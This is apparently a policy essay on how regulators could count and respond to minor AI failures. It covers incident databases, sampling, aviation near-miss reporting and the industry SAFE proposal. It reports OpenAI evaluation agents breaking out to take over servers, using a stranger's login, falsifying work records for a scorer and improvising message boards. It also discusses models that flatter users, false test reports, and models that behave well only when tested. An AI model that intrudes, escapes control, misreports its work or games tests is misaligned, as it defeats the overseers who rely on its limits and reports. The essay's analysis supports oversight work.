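According to The Decoder, METR has recorded dozens more incidents of agents acting against their developers' or users' intentions at all the major AI companies, and wants companies to log them systematically. But a list of incidents that someone thought worth recording leaves out the anomalies that everyone ignored because nothing came of them. Without those, no one can calculate how often such anomalies precede serious harm.

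Another reading is that this was mainly a security failure. OpenAI gave many agents the same login to a server that could reach the internet, and did not run its usual monitoring of agents' reasoning during these evaluations. In later tests, adding the instructions and software setup of the public ChatGPT made agents over 100 times less likely to attack infrastructure. Cris Thomas of the security company Semgrep, quoted in *OpenAI* (Muncaster, 2026), blames the people who decided "it was safe to keep running after the warning signs started flashing".

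Better security could well have prevented the intrusion, but Thomas's criticism also assumes that there were signs to act on. The two explanations are compatible, since stronger barriers would have helped and so would agents that stopped when a task was impossible. In early July, OpenAI's staff repaired a security flaw without dealing with the agents' behaviour, and the agents got out again less than a day after evaluations resumed.

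The incident does not support treating sycophancy as a precursor, because sycophancy is not among OpenAI's four patterns and these agents had no customer to flatter. Minor deception has a closer link, because some agents tried to falsify the records of their work to satisfy the scorer. At least 7% of the transcripts contained small tests of such tricks. Still, most of the early signs were more serious than a false test report. An agent that takes over a server has already committed an unauthorised intrusion, even if the server belongs to its developer.

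### The European Commission's questions

In November 2026 the European Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their recent safety incidents. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission wants to know how many incidents there were, where they affected the EU, and how the companies have changed their risk assessments, security and safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

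The number of incidents would help outsiders judge how unusual the Hugging Face case was only if the companies also counted events that ended harmlessly. The June alert might not appear in a list of "incidents", since the staff who investigated it let the run continue. A total could also hide a change in severity, as it would have during the main model's training.

In an open letter, several campaign groups, two members of the European Parliament and researchers including Stuart Russell ask the Commission to follow its questions with evaluations of the models and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also want the EU to be able to check what companies tell it.

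## Could regulators track minor failures without policing each one?

A regulator could count small AI failures without punishing anyone for them, as health departments count flu cases every winter. This would cost much less than enforcement, and it would show how often small failures happen and how often nothing worse follows. The evidence so far mostly lacks both figures.

### Matching the response to the risk and the firm

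In the second part of their 2012 paper, Black and Baldwin offer regulators a tool for handling low risks called GRID (Good Regulatory Intervention Design). It combines their four types of low risk with four types of firm, sorted by how willing and able they are to comply. They suggest a level of effort for each combination, where "high" means high only relative to other low risks.

| Firm | Low by nature, stable | Low through good management, stable | Low by nature, may change or accumulate | Low through good management, may change or accumulate |
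|---|---|---|---|---|
| Willing and able | Low | Low | Low | Low |
| Willing, less able | Low | Low | Medium-low | Medium-low |
| Less willing, able | Medium | Medium | Medium | High |
| Less willing, less able | Medium | Medium | High | High |

The regulator then chooses from a list of 22 tools, several of which are cheap:

- Registration tells an agency which firms exist and where they are, without a licence for each.
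- Random inspections take little planning, and publicity about them can deter other firms.
- Themed inspections check many firms for a single problem. (When Britain's workplace safety agency tried them, inspectors felt unable to act on dangers outside the theme.)
- Self-reporting leaves most of the checking to firms. Several American states combined it with a few targeted and random inspections, and compliance improved.
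- Proxy measures replace visits with an indirect sign, such as the quality of the water downstream.

Officials tried GRID on septic tanks, of which Ireland alone has more than 300,000. They judged that most owners had little motivation to maintain their tanks and little idea how, and that the pollution could accumulate. Because there were far too many tanks to inspect routinely, the officials preferred to sample rivers first and look more closely where the water was dirty. They also wanted to ask owners to certify their own tanks and manufacturers to design better ones. Waiting for complaints would not have worked because, as Black and Baldwin point out, people complain when a river turns purple, but diffuse pollution is hard for anyone to notice.

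According to LSE, where both worked, Ireland developed a national inspection plan for septic tanks as a result, and Scotland's regulator used the framework for petrol stations and dry cleaners. This is evidence that agencies found GRID usable, but not that pollution fell.

### GRID and the flattering assistant

The hypothetical assistant that overpraises its 20 million users would fall in the third column. Its maker can clearly reduce flattery but may be less willing to, since users reward praise with high ratings, so GRID would suggest a medium level of effort. If the same company sold a coding agent whose false reports engineers had to catch, that agent would fall in the fourth column, and GRID would suggest a high level of effort.

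For the assistant, an agency could start by registering the model and its number of users. Twice a year it could run a themed check by sending every large assistant the same few thousand test questions. The company would report how often its model flattered people in real conversations, and the agency would recheck some of those conversations. The agency would not investigate individual compliments, and would step in only if the rate rose or the company's figures proved wrong.

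This should be easier than regulating septic tanks, because one company can correct the fault for all 20 million users. But the agency has to judge how willing the company is to do so, and a well-written policy on flattery may make it look more willing than it is.

### A million reports a week

An agency that asked for a report on every failure would soon have more than it could read. Suppose people hold ten billion conversations with chatbots a week, and companies must report each one that an automatic filter flags as harmful. If the filter flags one in 10,000, the agency receives a million reports a week.

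By comparison, the main American system for reporting aviation hazards received about 2,040 reports a week in 2023, according to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*. Two analysts screen each report. If each analyst took ten minutes, screening a million reports a week would require more than 8,000 full-time analysts. In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) warn against setting the reporting threshold so low that reports overwhelm the system.

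Estimating how often a failure happens takes far less work than policing each one. The agency picks conversations at random, each with the same chance of selection, and has people rate them. If 1,000 out of 10,000 contain flattery, the estimated rate is 10%. The usual margin of error is about 2 × √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the rate and n is the sample size. Here it is 0.6 percentage points, so the true rate is probably between 9.4% and 10.6%. The formula doesn't include the total number of conversations, so a sample of 10,000 works as well for ten billion conversations as for ten million.

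Measuring rare failures requires larger samples. If a failure occurs in one conversation in 10,000, a sample of 10,000 will include one case on average and often none. A sample of a million would include about 100, give or take 20. A model could read the sample first, as Claude did for Sharma and colleagues, and the agency's staff would then check about 100 flagged conversations instead of a million.

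Sampling can also reveal changes that users miss. Samples of 1,000 relevant answers before and after an update would probably be enough to detect a rise from 20% to 25% in how often a model agrees with users' false beliefs.

Sampling conversations doesn't help people whose conversations are left out, so companies would still have to respond at once to a user who is planning suicide. Researchers would have to follow a sample of consenting users over time to find slow changes in one person.

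### What the existing databases count

The existing public databases depend on somebody noticing a failure and writing about it, rather than on sampling. The AI Incident Database, which was still publishing regular roundups in August 2026, collects reports of harms and near harms, and people review each one before adding it. Wei and Heim note that most of its top contributors come from civil society, and that such databases often lack the details needed to learn from an incident. The AI Incident Database can record a lawsuit over a death, but it will miss most of the false test reports that programmers ignore.

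The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) runs a monitor that finds AI incidents and hazards in news reports. According to the *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service processes over 150,000 articles a day, and language models pick out between 10 and 30 incidents and hazards a day. The OECD acknowledges that these are probably only a subset of the total.

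Such a count depends on what journalists find interesting. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), an OECD presentation, found that reported incidents were rising but their share of all AI-related events in the news was stable. The rise may therefore reflect more news about AI, more use of AI, or both.

The OECD has also designed a standard 29-item form for reporting incidents, set out in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025). The form's definition of an incident includes a "series of events", so it could cover a year of small harms that California's single-incident test would exclude. The form also covers hazards, meaning events that could plausibly lead to harm.

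Only seven of the form's 29 items are mandatory, and they do not include the name of the AI system, its developer or the number of people affected. A thousand reports of flattery might therefore not show which model flatters most. Countries can make more items mandatory, but the form does not oblige anyone to report.

Another approach is to report the fault in the model instead of each conversation in which it appears. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* presents a working demo of FLARE-AI, an open-source system for doing this. One report on how to reproduce a fault could replace many reports of its effects, though it would not show how often the fault occurs in ordinary use.

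### Near misses in aviation

In October 1974 a United Airlines crew misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control, began to descend and barely missed a mountain. The airline warned its own pilots but not other airlines. Six weeks later a TWA crew made the same mistake and crashed, as *Cross-Industry Applications of a Confidential Reporting Model* recounts.

The crash led to the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which began in 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others send reports to NASA, which has no power to punish them. The Federal Aviation Administration waives fines and suspensions for people who report a violation within ten days, if it was inadvertent, involved no crime or accident, and was their first in five years. NASA's analysts remove names from the reports, destroy the originals and put the most useful reports in a public database.

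About 42% of reports involve no broken rule, according to the pilots' association AOPA, so immunity is not the only reason people file them. By the end of 2023, NASA had received over two million reports and sent out 7,436 safety alerts. One alert prompted Los Angeles airport to enlarge a painted marking that pilots could miss in bad weather.

ASRS is good at finding hazards but cannot measure how common they are. Reports fell by 39% between 2019 and 2020, when the pandemic grounded much of the world's air traffic, and the count alone cannot show whether flying became safer. The model has also proved hard to copy. Wei and Heim report that only 23 of 800 companies joined a similar system for American railways, also run by NASA.

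ARI's *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database* (2025) proposes a confidential federal hub for AI incidents, partly modelled on ASRS. It argues that systems without legal guarantees of confidentiality mostly collect incidents that have already been in the news. The Federation of American Scientists supports a voluntary hub of the same kind. Dixon and Frase's *AI Incidents* (2025) proposes combining voluntary reports with mandatory ones and reports from the public.

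The industry has its own plan, the Shared AI Findings Exchange (SAFE), which an alliance including Nvidia, Cisco and CrowdStrike published as a draft in August 2026. According to Axios' *Tech companies propose tracking rogue AI agents* (2026), members would report within four business days if an AI system entered someone else's system without permission. They would also report certain near misses and preserve the agent's records. Members could not claim as an excuse that the agent mistook its environment for a simulation.

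Under these rules, OpenAI would have had to report its agent's use of a stranger's login at Hugging Face in May 2026, if OpenAI had been a member and had noticed the incident. The agents' takeover of the package server in June might have counted as a near miss. But SAFE is for security incidents, so it would not collect cases of flattery or ordinary false test reports.

SAFE also lacks two features that helped ASRS succeed. It offers companies no formal legal protection when they disclose a failure, and no public body like NASA would run it. The Linux Foundation's *Proposing the SAFE Working Group* (2026) promises independent governance instead. In CircleID's *Safe for Whom?*, Gabriel Accascina, a pilot and former United Nations official, worries that the lessons may stay among SAFE's members. He wants individual reports to be confidential and the lessons public by default.

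Even a well-run reporting system would depend on people recognising failures. Pilots usually know when they have had a near miss, but users often don't know when an AI has given them bad advice. The most useful reports would probably come from engineers at AI companies, who could describe agents that got past a safeguard and alerts that nobody followed up.

### Published rates and outside audits

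Black and Baldwin's list of tools includes mandatory disclosure of performance and benchmarking, which compares firms on the same measure. Each AI developer could publish how often its model endorses a false belief, or claims to have done work that, according to its log, it did not do. The second rate is easier to measure, because raters can disagree about what counts as flattery but can check a claim against a log. Published rates would expose gradual changes and let customers compare models. They would miss any failure that nobody had thought to measure, such as the message boards that OpenAI's agents improvised.

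Someone also has to check the numbers. Belli (2026), in *AI Chatbots Need the Guardrails Social Media Never Got*, argues for outside audits because developers now choose their own tests and define what counts as harmful. Only the user and the company can see a conversation, so outsiders depend on the company for access. Belli, who co-founded Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, recalls that in 2021 Facebook suspended the accounts of New York University researchers who were studying political ads on its platform.

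Belli's model is European food law, which defines what is safe and has national authorities take samples. England's environmental regulator monitored pig and poultry farms more cheaply by using the companies that already inspected them every year for supermarkets, and cut its own visits from two a year to one every three years. An AI auditor could similarly rescore a random sample of a company's conversations. If the company had reported flattery in 2% of them and the auditor found it in 6%, the agency would know to investigate that company. But an auditor that depends on the company for its fees may be lenient, so the agency would have to recheck some of the audits itself.

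### When a total should trigger action

Tracking achieves little if nobody has to act when the total becomes large. Black and Baldwin do not set a threshold, but a legislature could specify the total above which a harm moves to a higher tier. Two partial precedents are the British financial regulator's £150 million mark for a regulatory failure and the Digital Services Act's threshold of 45 million users.

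Suppose the trigger is ten million answers a week that endorse a false belief. A model that gives 400 million relevant answers a week and endorses the belief in 2% of them is below the trigger, at eight million. Its developer then halves the rate to 1%, but use of the model triples. The total rises to 12 million and the trigger applies, even though the model has improved. A regulator who looked only at the published rate would miss the rise in the total.

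A trigger based on money would be closer to the actual harm but harder to calculate. If the flattering assistant costs its average user between €4 and €80 a year, the total could be anywhere from €80 million to €1.6 billion. A two-stage system would therefore make sense. Passing the first threshold would oblige the company to measure the harm, for instance by giving a random group of users a blunter version. Binding duties would follow only if the measured harm was large.

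Ten companies with nine million bad answers each would all stay below the trigger, so the agency would also need to count bad answers across the industry. But a total is the wrong test for failures that matter mainly as warnings, such as an agent taking over a company's server.

### Honest companies, gamed tests and private conversations

A company that looks hard for failures will find more of them. Suppose two companies' chatbots each flatter users in 3% of conversations. One company searches thoroughly and reports 3%, while the other uses a crude filter and reports 1%. Customers and journalists will probably think the second company's chatbot is better. One auditor could largely solve this problem for published rates by applying the same test to both chatbots, but that wouldn't solve it for voluntary reports.

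Legal protection would encourage companies to report, but it could also help them avoid responsibility. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the reports were protected from use in lawsuits. Wei and Heim suggest that learning from failures and punishing them may require separate systems. ASRS separates the two by excluding crimes and accidents from its immunity.

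Companies may also exploit the definitions. Some American states did not require companies to report breaches of encrypted data, and companies stayed silent even when thieves had also taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13%. An AI company could similarly relabel flattery as encouragement, or train its model on the published test questions. A reward-seeking model might even behave well only when it detects a test. An agency would therefore need new test questions and samples of real conversations.

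But real conversations contain private information. Belli points out that users tell chatbots directly what social media companies could only infer, including sensitive medical information. If a law made companies keep more logs for auditors, thieves and advertisers would have more to gain from them. A company could rate conversations on its own servers and release only the totals, but then nobody outside the company could check the ratings. Auditors could read conversations only from users who consent, but those conversations may be less troubling than the rest.

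The remaining objection is that counting small failures takes staff away from grave dangers, as attention to slips and trips did in the mining and chemical industries. The number of staff needed depends on how precise the figures must be. At five minutes per conversation, rating 10,000 conversations takes about 830 hours, or half a year's work for one person. Doing this every quarter for ten models would occupy about 20 people. Samples of 1,000 would occupy two and still be large enough to detect a rise in flattery from 10% to 15%. Those two people could otherwise be testing whether a model helps with cyberattacks, so an agency would do well to fix the budget for counting in advance and make companies do most of the rating.
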